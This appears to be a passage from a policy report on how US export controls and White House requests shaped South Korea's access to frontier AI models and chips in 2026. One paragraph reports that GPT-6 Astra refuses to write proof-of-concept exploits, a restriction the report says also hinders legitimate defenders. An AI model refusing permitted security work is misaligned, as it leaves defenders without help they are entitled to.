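The letter's geographical reach was also unusual. Its argument about military intelligence concerned a few hostile countries, but its licence requirement applied to every foreigner in the world, without distinguishing close partners from other countries. The January 2025 rule had put South Korea among 18 close partners that would receive lighter treatment.

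Mayer Brown gives the government some support, saying that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. It also offers a narrower reading of the order, in which BIS wanted to control dangerous output from these two models and was not claiming authority over AI services in general. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, makes a broader point that also supports the government. Export law assumes that something moves from one place to another, but people abroad can use a hosted model's dangerous abilities while the technology stays in the country. If attackers can rent those abilities, controlling only the weights leaves much of the government's concern unaddressed.

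Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department, while Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable 5, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The 2018 act makes such cases difficult because it exempts decisions made under it from the law normally used to challenge government agencies in court. The department lifted the controls within a week of the first reports of the suit, but that did not settle whether it had the authority to impose them.

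A foreign government has even fewer options. Seoul had no contract with Washington for access to Claude. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied users had no contractual remedy when they lost the models.

### Reactions in Seoul and Ottawa

The Korean government's first response suggests it had little or no warning. On Sunday 14 June, a science ministry official said the ministry was "currently verifying the facts" and discussing a response with the Office of National Security (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*).

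Korean experts drew different lessons. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, expected Washington to reserve advanced AI for countries it trusts, and wanted Seoul to use its strength in chip manufacturing to become one of them. He thought replacing the leading models with Korean ones would be extremely difficult. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI policy, wanted South Korea to keep cooperating with other countries while building its own capabilities. Sung Kim, who runs the AI start-up Upstage, called AI "a strategic national asset" and urged the country to become as self-reliant as possible, Business Standard reported. Upstage was one of four companies competing for places in a government programme to build Korean models, so the order strengthened its case for public money.

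The government moved towards Ha's position. On 17 June, it signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the day the company opened its Seoul office. A month later, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that South Korea would train its existing models on security data to produce a cybersecurity model by the end of the year, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026).

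Shin reports in *Anthropic*, an article for the Korean business daily Edaily, that Chris Chauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, said at the Seoul opening that he was confident the model would return within a few days. The model returned two weeks later. Chauri may have been reassuring customers, but his forecast also shows that even the supplier could promise them little.

Canada had a more direct reason to complain, because staff at Legion and elsewhere could not use a product they would normally share with their American colleagues. Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against depending on a handful of AI tools.

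### How much the episode proves

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the order that the United States can withdraw frontier AI in days, without notice or regard for alliances. One could reply that the system corrected itself. The general ban on Fable 5 lasted 19 days, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the government relented once the company had fixed a specific fault. Chauri called it a very limited case. A bank that had planned for a short outage would have had little trouble.

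The record does not show that Washington exempted its allies. The exemption of 26 June went to American organisations, and ordinary Korean customers got Fable 5 back only when everyone else did. *US tightens AI export controls, extending restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Ko, 2026) reported on 29 June that Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were generally expected to still have only limited access.

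Ko's report also gives reason to doubt that a customer can simply move to another American firm. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request. Ko describes this restriction as an extension of export controls, but OpenAI described it as a request, and the executive order behind it set up a voluntary review. The Korean science ministry had joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme a month earlier and still could not get the model. For a few days, Korean organisations could get neither company's newest model, though both firms' older ones remained available. South Korea therefore seems more likely to lose the newest models temporarily than to lose all American models at once.

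Two older American controls help to show how such disputes develop over a longer period.

In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software with weapons, and companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser. The American version encrypted messages with a 128-bit key, and the export version used a 40-bit key, which has only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days, using computers he and his colleagues already had. American software companies complained for years that the restrictions helped foreign competitors win sales, and in January 2000 Washington dropped most of the rules.

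Commercial pressure worked much faster in June 2026, when Anthropic and its American customers were losing the product as well. But the encryption rules were also failing because the mathematics was public, so a competent programmer anywhere could write strong encryption without American help. Nobody can rebuild Mythos 5 from published papers, so Korean users could not have recreated it if Washington had kept the order in force, though they could have turned to older American models or Chinese ones.

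South Korea's response to the encryption rules shows the risk of adopting a substitute hastily. In 1998 the government's information security agency, which later became part of KISA, developed a 128-bit cipher called SEED. Korean banks supplied it through an add-on that worked only in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Foreign browsers soon offered strong encryption to everyone, but Koreans still needed Internet Explorer to bank and shop online for more than a decade. The cipher was sound, but requiring everyone to use it through one product caused the problem. A ministry could repeat that mistake by building public services that run only on a Korean model.

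Satellite navigation is a better precedent for an ally that wants insurance. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. It stopped doing so in May 2000 but kept control of the system. In 2002, despite American objections, European governments decided to pay for their own satellite system, Galileo, which began offering services in 2016 and has cost more than €10 billion. The United States had not cut Europe off, but European governments did not want their transport and emergency services to depend on another country's decisions. South Korea has since begun building its own regional navigation system.

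Europe built Galileo without giving up GPS. In 2004 the European Union and the United States agreed to make their signals compatible, and ordinary phones now use both. A Korean fallback for AI could work the same way, with software that normally calls an American model and switches to another when the connection fails.

A Korean substitute for American AI models would differ from Galileo in cost and quality. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, and Galileo's positions are at least as accurate as those of GPS. An AI model can fall behind within months, and a Korean one would start behind the American models. South Korea would have to keep paying for a backup that provided a weaker service. For loan summaries, an older American model or a downloaded open-weight one would be enough. The case for paying more is strongest for KISA, whose work depends on finding flaws before attackers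 do.

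## Who decides now which allies get the newest American models?

Formally, the developers decide, since no act of Congress requires them to ask permission before releasing a model and the White House denies that it approves releases. But during 2026 the White House asked developers to delay a model, to drop a Korean customer and to keep new models from British testers, and as far as is publicly known, they complied each time. An American company and a few American officials therefore settle between them the terms on which South Korea gets the newest models.

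### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) carries the full text, which told agencies to design a review for models that are unusually good at hacking. A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

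1. The developer shows the government a model that is still in development. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, applies a classified test of hacking ability, and its director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
3. The developer and officials together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
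4. The developer releases the model more widely. The order sets no timetable for this.

The order does not define a trusted partner or mention allies. The users it names are all American, from federal agencies and state governments to small-town hospitals, banks and power companies.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and prioritize and distribute patches. The administration launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the clearinghouse would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. That claim came from one anonymous source, and the order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing users. A White House official told CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of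 releases "rest entirely with the companies".

### What is binding

| Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies. Nobody outside government can go to court to enforce it. |
| NSA's "covered" label | Nobody by itself. It marks the models to which the voluntary steps apply. |
| Pre-release review and choice of trusted partners | Nobody; developers may decline. |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Nobody; companies may stay out. |
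| White House requests to a developer | Nobody. |
| Commerce Department export-control letter | The company that receives it, although lawyers dispute whether export law covers hosted models. |

Under the order, its review provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the measure in the last row of the table makes the others compulsory anyway. He treats the June order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer that turns down a request.

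He is right that the threat exists, but it can't explain every restriction. Anthropic limited the first Mythos to selected organisations in April, before the executive order or any use of export controls against a model. Developers have their own reasons to keep a strong hacking tool from the public, including the damage to their reputations if criminals use it. The releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra reflect both the threat and developers' own concerns.

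### GPT-5.6: a government request

GPT-5.6 arrived before officials had finished designing the review. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would release the model first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science policy office. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

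OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June. Employees had heard that 20 partners would get access, with Amazon's cloud service as one route, according to Quartz (2026). In its public announcement, which was milder than Altman's memo, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. But it also objected to the arrangement, saying it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default" and listing "global partners" among those losing out, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

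Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that it approves nothing. Still, the bank in Seoul would have waited only about twelve days for a better model, and its existing one would have kept working.

### GPT-6 Astra: a split release

OpenAI controlled access to Astra's most dangerous abilities separately from its general ones. On 1 September it said the model would come out soon but a small group of testers would get its strongest cyber functions first. Two days later it opened Astra to organisations in its security programme, Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

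The version on general sale reviews code for weaknesses and writes patches. It refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are small programs that prove an attacker could use a flaw (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Security teams write such programs to decide which reported flaws to fix first, so the refusal also hinders defenders.

Fortune (2026) reported that the testers with full access include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, but that OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, the part of the programme for defensive work. It counts on security customers for revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to widen access.

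OpenAI presented the restriction as its own safety decision. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level in the company's internal risk policy, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The government may also have influenced the decision. Later that month, an American official said Washington's policy was to review "every new frontier model", which would include Astra.

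### Who got what

South Korea has done better with OpenAI than with Anthropic. The science ministry joined OpenAI's government programme in May, and by 12 June KISA, the Korean internet security agency, was testing a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, according to Edaily's *KISA, GPT-5.5 사이버 테스트…AI 보안 대응 산업화 시동* (2026). Within hours, Washington's order cut KISA off from Anthropic's Mythos, the stronger tool, but the agency still had the OpenAI model.

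By September, the Korean government and KISA could use models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber through both Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which covers authorised attack testing. OpenAI then said it would extend this access to at least five Korean companies, according to 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 사이버 보안 접근권 '데이브레이크' 韓 기업 5개사 확대*. Samsung SDS had announced the day before that it was joining as a pilot partner, and OpenAI's Korean head expected other Samsung companies to use the cyber models too, 이 reported in *오픈AI 코리아 1주년, 사용자 수 28배 증가 "한국은 AI 좋은 환경*.

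These announcements concern GPT-5.6 Cyber, a generation behind Astra. They don't establish that any Korean body had Astra's full cyber functions, although one might have, since OpenAI has refused to name its testers. In October the company said that many large Korean firms had adopted Daybreak or were considering it, according to 심's *오픈AI, 국내 기업 경영진에 AI 기반 사이버 방어 전략 소개*. OpenAI sells Daybreak, and its claim combines customers with firms that may never sign up.

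Britain wants the models for a different purpose, to test how dangerous they are before release. American developers have voluntarily given access to its AI Security Institute, the best-known of the public bodies that test AI models. The institute tested Astra before its launch, but its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that neither it nor anyone else outside the United States had Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and was "coordinating with the U.S. government" on access for others.

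On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official who explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request, but the British government played down its effect, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

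Washington then dropped the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. Developers could again give the institute early access without going against the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies answered Reuters' request for comment.

| Body | Access | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
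| KISA, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix | Early Mythos, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing | From early June; cut off on 12 June |
| KISA | GPT-5.5 cyber model | Testing by 12 June |
| Korean government and KISA | Models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, through Daybreak | By 9 September |
| Samsung SDS | Daybreak pilot partner | Announced 8 September |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra, for testing | Before release on 3 September |
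| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5.1 | Not available as of late September |
| Paying customers in South Korea, Japan and Europe | Astra without its advanced cyber functions | September |

The June order also stopped Japanese and EU institutions from using Mythos 5, and none of them had Mythos 5.1 in late September either. It is harder to tell which of them have places in the companies' security programmes, partly because OpenAI keeps some of its participant list private.

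British experts have tested American models since 2023, and their institute is better funded than any other government's. If Washington can interrupt that relationship with a phone call, South Korea can't assume that a memorandum with OpenAI or Anthropic will protect its own access. The British case is also somewhat encouraging, because officials changed their minds within about three weeks of the first press report.

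### What Washington has not published

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published on 13 October by the law and security site Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework itself, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Telegraph's report two days earlier concerned only Britain and left the last question open.

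The criteria for becoming a trusted partner are also unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America and the programme as baffling to outsiders. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, advises companies that want the status to "engage carefully" with the government.

Because of these gaps, KISA can't tell which new model will arrive late, so it can't schedule security work around a release. A Korean manufacturer with plants in China also can't tell whether those plants disqualify it from access. That is a reasonable worry after the White House pushed SK Telecom out of Project Glasswing over suspected Chinese links.

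Officials and companies have since discussed safety controls more than access. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The companies agreed to have external auditors in place by the end of the year and board committees reviewing compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House's account of the meeting included no commitment on allies' access.

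### The case for secrecy and the case against

American officials want American systems patched before a new model spreads, because a model that finds flaws quickly helps whoever uses it first. The official who spoke to Politico made this argument, and it fits the order's stated aims of protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. Each additional user also gives hostile governments another place from which to steal access. Publishing the classified test would reveal to foreign intelligence services which abilities the NSA fears most, and would let developers train a model to score just below the threshold.

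Allies get some benefit from an American head start, because when American defenders find a flaw in Windows or a common web server, the patch protects Korean computers too. But the US government is unlikely to look for flaws in a Korean bank's own software or a Korean power company's control system. KISA or the company itself needs the model to find those flaws, and a delay leaves the system exposed if attackers get a comparable tool first.

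American and British critics mostly object to the lack of rules. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to require public reasons and allow appeals to the courts. Without those, he argues, a president could favour a company in which his family has invested, or give one political party's staff the best model before an election. Conner doesn't allege that either has happened. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the concern that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics. An essay in War on the Rocks finds the legal basis for the June order unsettled and blames the episode on the lack of any trusted, standard process for testing a claim that a model is dangerous.

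Others think the restrictions will backfire commercially. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, responded to the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July by warning that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". Lawfare published a similar argument that sudden cut-offs lead foreign buyers to look elsewhere. It cited OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That rise began long before the June order, and OpenRouter attracts programmers who shop around on price, so the figures are weak evidence of how a Korean bank or ministry would react to a cut-off.

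The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for the NSA's test than for the rest of the framework. Attackers would learn little from a published rule on which allied agencies may apply, how long a decision takes and how to contest a refusal. Officials, however, could no longer exclude a company such as SK Telecom by making a private request without explanation. If their evidence came from intelligence they couldn't make public, they would need a confidential channel to the ally's government. Washington and Seoul already have one as military allies.

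## Can South Korea get enough computing power?

South Korea can buy as many advanced American AI chips as it can pay for, supply with electricity and get Nvidia to deliver. Washington has never capped its purchases, and the rule that tightened the chip trade in November 2026 does not restrict ordinary Korean buyers. The chips on order are enough to run good models domestically and, from 2027, to train one on the scale of the largest models of 2025. However, the leading American developers use far more chips, and those South Korea buys remain subject to US export law after they arrive.

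### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule" to manage how AI computing power spread around the world. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. It also sorted countries into three tiers.

- **Eighteen close allies and partners** were exempt: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
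- **Most other countries** could expect licences up to a national cap. A small buyer could import a modest amount each year, equal to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, without one.
- **Countries under a US arms embargo**, including China, could expect a refusal.

The diffusion rule would also have let a company from a top-tier country such as South Korea build data centres across most of the world with one approval, as long as it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A Korean trade ministry official expected the rule to have no effect on the country's chip imports, ZDNet Korea reported at the time.

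In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, so nobody ever had to comply.

South Korea lost little in practice when the 2025 rule was repealed, since it can still import chips without a licence. But the rule had listed it for favourable treatment, and no equivalent list has replaced that one. The repeal also deleted the rule's entry for model weights. To keep an American developer's weights out of South Korea, Washington will need a new rule or another letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

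### What the November 2026 rule controls

Until November, the chip controls mostly covered shipments. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. American officials had known about this gap for years. They acted after reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and a large Nvidia customer, had sent chips on to China, which Megaspeed denies.

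The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS used an emergency-style procedure to issue it without the usual prior consultation. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was split. An ally seeking changes may therefore be dealing with a licensing office that did not set the policy.

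The rule measures computing power in "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The rule's threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 16,000). It takes fewer than 90 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to reach the threshold.

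The control works as follows:

1. Before it ships advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world, a supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use.
2. The supplier needs a licence if the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. BIS decides each application case by case.
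3. After delivery, the duty falls on whoever holds the chips. A data centre that later starts providing that much power to a Chinese company needs permission from BIS, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
4. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, which runs to 17 February 2027.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the threshold applies across data centres that pool their resources, so operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among several sites. It adds that the rule covers a customer from another country who trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

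The effect on a Korean cloud company depends almost entirely on its customers.

| What the Korean company does | Does anyone need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| Buys Nvidia chips to serve Korean banks and ministries | No, but the supplier must be able to show who the customers are |
| Rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company, its only such customer | No, unless that customer uses more than half of the data centre's computing power |
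| Rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, or to a Korean firm training a model for it | Yes |
| Rents out 1,000 H100s only to recommend products in a Chinese shopping app | No, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS |
| Opens its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes, for each shipment of advanced chips |

The fourth row is less certain than it looks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's introduction gives such operators only 90 days before they need a licence, but its main text exempts them outright.

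Most Korean operators belong in the first row, and for them the rule means more paperwork. The rule could matter more if Chinese firms that lose capacity in Southeast Asia seek it in Korea. Chinese AI companies were already trying to reserve space in overseas data centres before the rule came out, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

The rule faces the same legal objection as the June order against Anthropic, that remote use is not an export, and the Remote Access Security Act has still not become law. WilmerHale concludes that BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. A Korean cloud company would still be unwise to rely on that argument, because it will want next year's Nvidia chips whatever a court decides.

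Samsung faces a separate problem in its contract chip factories. American rules treat any advanced logic chip as an AI chip for data centres unless someone shows otherwise. Factories and approved packaging companies could previously vouch for a chip themselves, but BIS has narrowed that route for designers from China, Singapore and some other countries, who now generally need American approval. Samsung and Korean packaging firms could lose orders or wait longer for them, according to Electronic Times' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026). Korean chip designers should have less trouble, because South Korea belongs to a group of countries whose designers can qualify as "authorized". Israel is outside that group, and its designers need individual approval.

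### Why Singapore's inclusion matters

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The US government sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up in China. The rule raises the number of destinations that require such licences from about 40 to about 45, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

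Singapore's inclusion is surprising because it is a close American security partner. Like South Korea, it is a founding member of Pax Silica, the coalition on AI and chip supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its police also helped American investigators look into Megaspeed. Kevin Chen, an analyst at a Singapore think tank, concludes in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Washington will now act alone on chips even at its partners' expense.

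South Korea's case differs from Singapore's in ways that should reassure Seoul. South Korea was among the eighteen countries in the 2025 top tier, while Singapore was not. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, or $10.2 billion, in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Reports have alleged that Megaspeed's network sent at least $7.5 billion of chips on to China, and nobody has made a public allegation on that scale about South Korea.

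Still, having been in the old top tier may offer little protection. The Information had reported that a version of the rule would also cover Norway, one of the eighteen, though the rule BIS issued does not. BIS can add countries later, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. Seoul's best protection is probably to police its own chip imports well, because BIS will judge licence applications for the five countries partly on how well each government enforces export rules and works with American officials.

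If Washington did add South Korea, Korean companies would suffer more than American ones. Companies headquartered in the United States can bring chips into the five countries without a licence as long as their suppliers file monthly reports, but Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, needs one. "Two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," the economist Ramkishen Rajan told The Business Times. Singtel expects little immediate harm because it has already installed two-thirds of the capacity planned for its AI service. Other buyers' shipments have stalled while suppliers work out what the rule requires, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*. Several suppliers, including Nvidia, have reportedly paused or cut deliveries, though Singapore's government says those reports are unconfirmed.

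The United Arab Emirates shows how a country can negotiate better terms. Most chip shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them, and named organisations need none. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports that Singapore's ministries say they are discussing "trusted access" for Singaporean companies with Washington.

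### How many chips, and whose

In October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, Nvidia announced that South Korea would get about 260,000 of its AI chips. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and the government were each to receive about 50,000, and Naver about 60,000. The sales were planned over several years, with no public delivery schedule. Neither Nvidia nor the Korean government publishes a running total of deliveries, so outsiders can't tell how many of the chips have arrived.

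The state's own purchases are easier to track. The government ordered 13,136 chips in 2025 and another 9,704 in June 2026, according to *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* (Kim, 2026). The total of 22,840 is about 9% of 260,000. The June 2026 order includes 2,016 Vera Rubin chips, and the government wants 10,000 more in 2027 for a planned national frontier model. The companies on Nvidia's list may have bought many more with their own money.

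Korean owners and American operators will both put chips on Korean soil, and the difference matters in a dispute.

| Project | Size | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| State purchase, 2025 | 13,136 chips, 10,456 of them for government use | Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud, Kakao |
| State purchase, 2026 | 9,704 chips, 6,376 of them for public programmes | Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Elice Group |
| National AI Computing Center | Room for 15,000 chips by 2028 | A company led by Samsung SDS, 29% publicly owned |
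| Frontier model project, 2027 | 10,000 Vera Rubin chips | Not yet decided |
| Ulsan data centre | About 60,000 chips planned, 103 megawatts by 2029 | Amazon's cloud business, with SK |
| OpenAI's planned sites with SK and Samsung | 20 megawatts at first, as a presidential aide described the plan in 2025 | OpenAI and its Korean partners; terms not public |

If the bank in Seoul ran an open-weight model on Naver's chips, its loan summaries would continue even if Washington ordered American firms to stop serving South Korea. If the bank used chips that Amazon runs in Ulsan, its data would also stay in Korea, but Amazon is an American company and would have to obey the order. A data centre's location determines which government can inspect the building and cut off its electricity, but whether the service continues depends more on the operator's nationality.

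Unlike Korean operators, American ones spend their own money, carry the risk that the equipment goes out of date, and could probably keep importing chips if BIS added South Korea to its list. A Korean company loses little by renting computing power from Amazon in Ulsan for ordinary business use, but Korean-run chips are worth a higher price for KISA or a hospital network that can't tolerate an interruption.

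Public money doesn't guarantee public control either. The government first proposed to hold 51% of the company operating the National AI Computing Center. Two tenders failed because private investors would have carried most of the cost with a minority of the votes. The final agreement in May 2026 left public bodies with 29%. Kim notes that the government has not published how much capacity the centre must keep for universities and start-ups when commercial customers offer to pay more. The government also has not published how heavily customers use the chips it has already bought.

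### Electricity

South Korea has enough electricity for the 260,000 chips Nvidia promised. A chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's main line in 2025, draws roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. All of the chips together would need about half a gigawatt, compared with the country's peak demand of about 97 gigawatts in August 2024.

The difficulty is getting electricity to the data centres. Most Korean data centres are in or near Seoul, where their customers and engineers are. Much of the country's electricity comes from far away, from nuclear and coal plants on the coasts and growing solar and wind farms in the south-west. Villagers along the route of a new transmission line often oppose it. KEPCO, the state electricity company, finished one high-voltage line in South Chungcheong province in 2025, more than 12 years late.

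The government has responded by making it harder to get large new grid connections around the capital. Since 2023, KEPCO has been able to refuse connections of 5 megawatts or more if they would strain the grid. Since June 2024, customers requesting 10 megawatts or more have had to pass a grid impact assessment. A cluster of 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would draw around 30 megawatts, so it would need one.

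That explains where developers are putting the big projects. Amazon and SK chose Ulsan, an industrial city in the south-east, beside a gas-fired power station that belongs to an SK company. The Samsung SDS group chose Haenam, on the south-western tip of the mainland, for the national computing centre. Distance from Seoul hardly affects the service, because a signal takes about two thousandths of a second to travel 400 kilometres through optical fibre, a delay the bank's credit officers would not notice. Staff may be harder to move, and a company may still prefer a data centre its engineers can drive to.

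American-run sites also compete with Korean ones for these connections. Amazon's 103 megawatts at Ulsan is more than three times what the planned Vera Rubin cluster needs. The national power supply is ample but few sites are suitable, so for the next few years the government's choice of whom to connect first could matter more than any American rule.

### What 10,000 chips could train

To judge whether the 2027 purchase is "enough", it helps to work out how long those chips would take to train a model of a known size. The time depends on four quantities:

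training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in total, among the most of any model at the time.

For speed, Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin chip at 17.5 quadrillion (1.75 × 10¹⁶) operations a second when it trains with 8-bit numbers. Chips never sustain that in a real training run, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Meta reported that it achieved about 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed when it trained its Llama 3 model. Assume 30% here, since the Korean team would be working with a new chip at its faster 8-bit setting. Then:

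5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 1.75 × 10¹⁶ × 0.3) ≈ 9.5 million seconds, or about 110 days.

The same calculation for other clusters shows the difference in scale. The American figures are for clusters as their builders planned them in 2025, with Blackwell chips that Nvidia rates at about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second.

| Cluster | Chips | Days to train a model of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin chips that South Korea ordered in June 2026 | 2,016 | 547 |
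| Planned Korean frontier cluster, 2027 | 10,000 | 110 |
| OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | about 400,000 | 10 |
| Musk's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee | about 550,000 | 7 |

This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Vera Rubin chips can also train with 4-bit numbers at twice the speed, which would cut the Korean run to about 55 days, but this method is newer and can make the model less accurate. If the team achieved only 20% of the chips' peak speed, the 8-bit run would take 165 days. No reasonable change in the assumptions would close the gap with Abilene, which is more than tenfold.

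Even so, 110 days is a practical length for a training run. At the same rate, the cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 22 days. A Korean company that did this would cross California's threshold for a frontier model, and South Korea would no longer count as an AI middle power under Schwab and colleagues' definition. Crossing the threshold would not show that the model was among the best, because the leading models keep using more computing power. Epoch has estimated that the amount used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If growth had continued at the lower rate, the leading models of mid-2027 would take sixteen times as many operations as Grok 4, and the Korean cluster would need nearly five years to train one.

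More money would help, up to a point. The government has set aside 3.9 trillion won ($2.9 billion) for the 10,000 chips, or about 390 million won each, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Companies that join must match the state's investment, and if they also spent their share on chips, the run would take about 55 days. Matching Abilene at the same price per chip would cost about 44 trillion won, or 6% of the 2026 national budget, excluding electricity.

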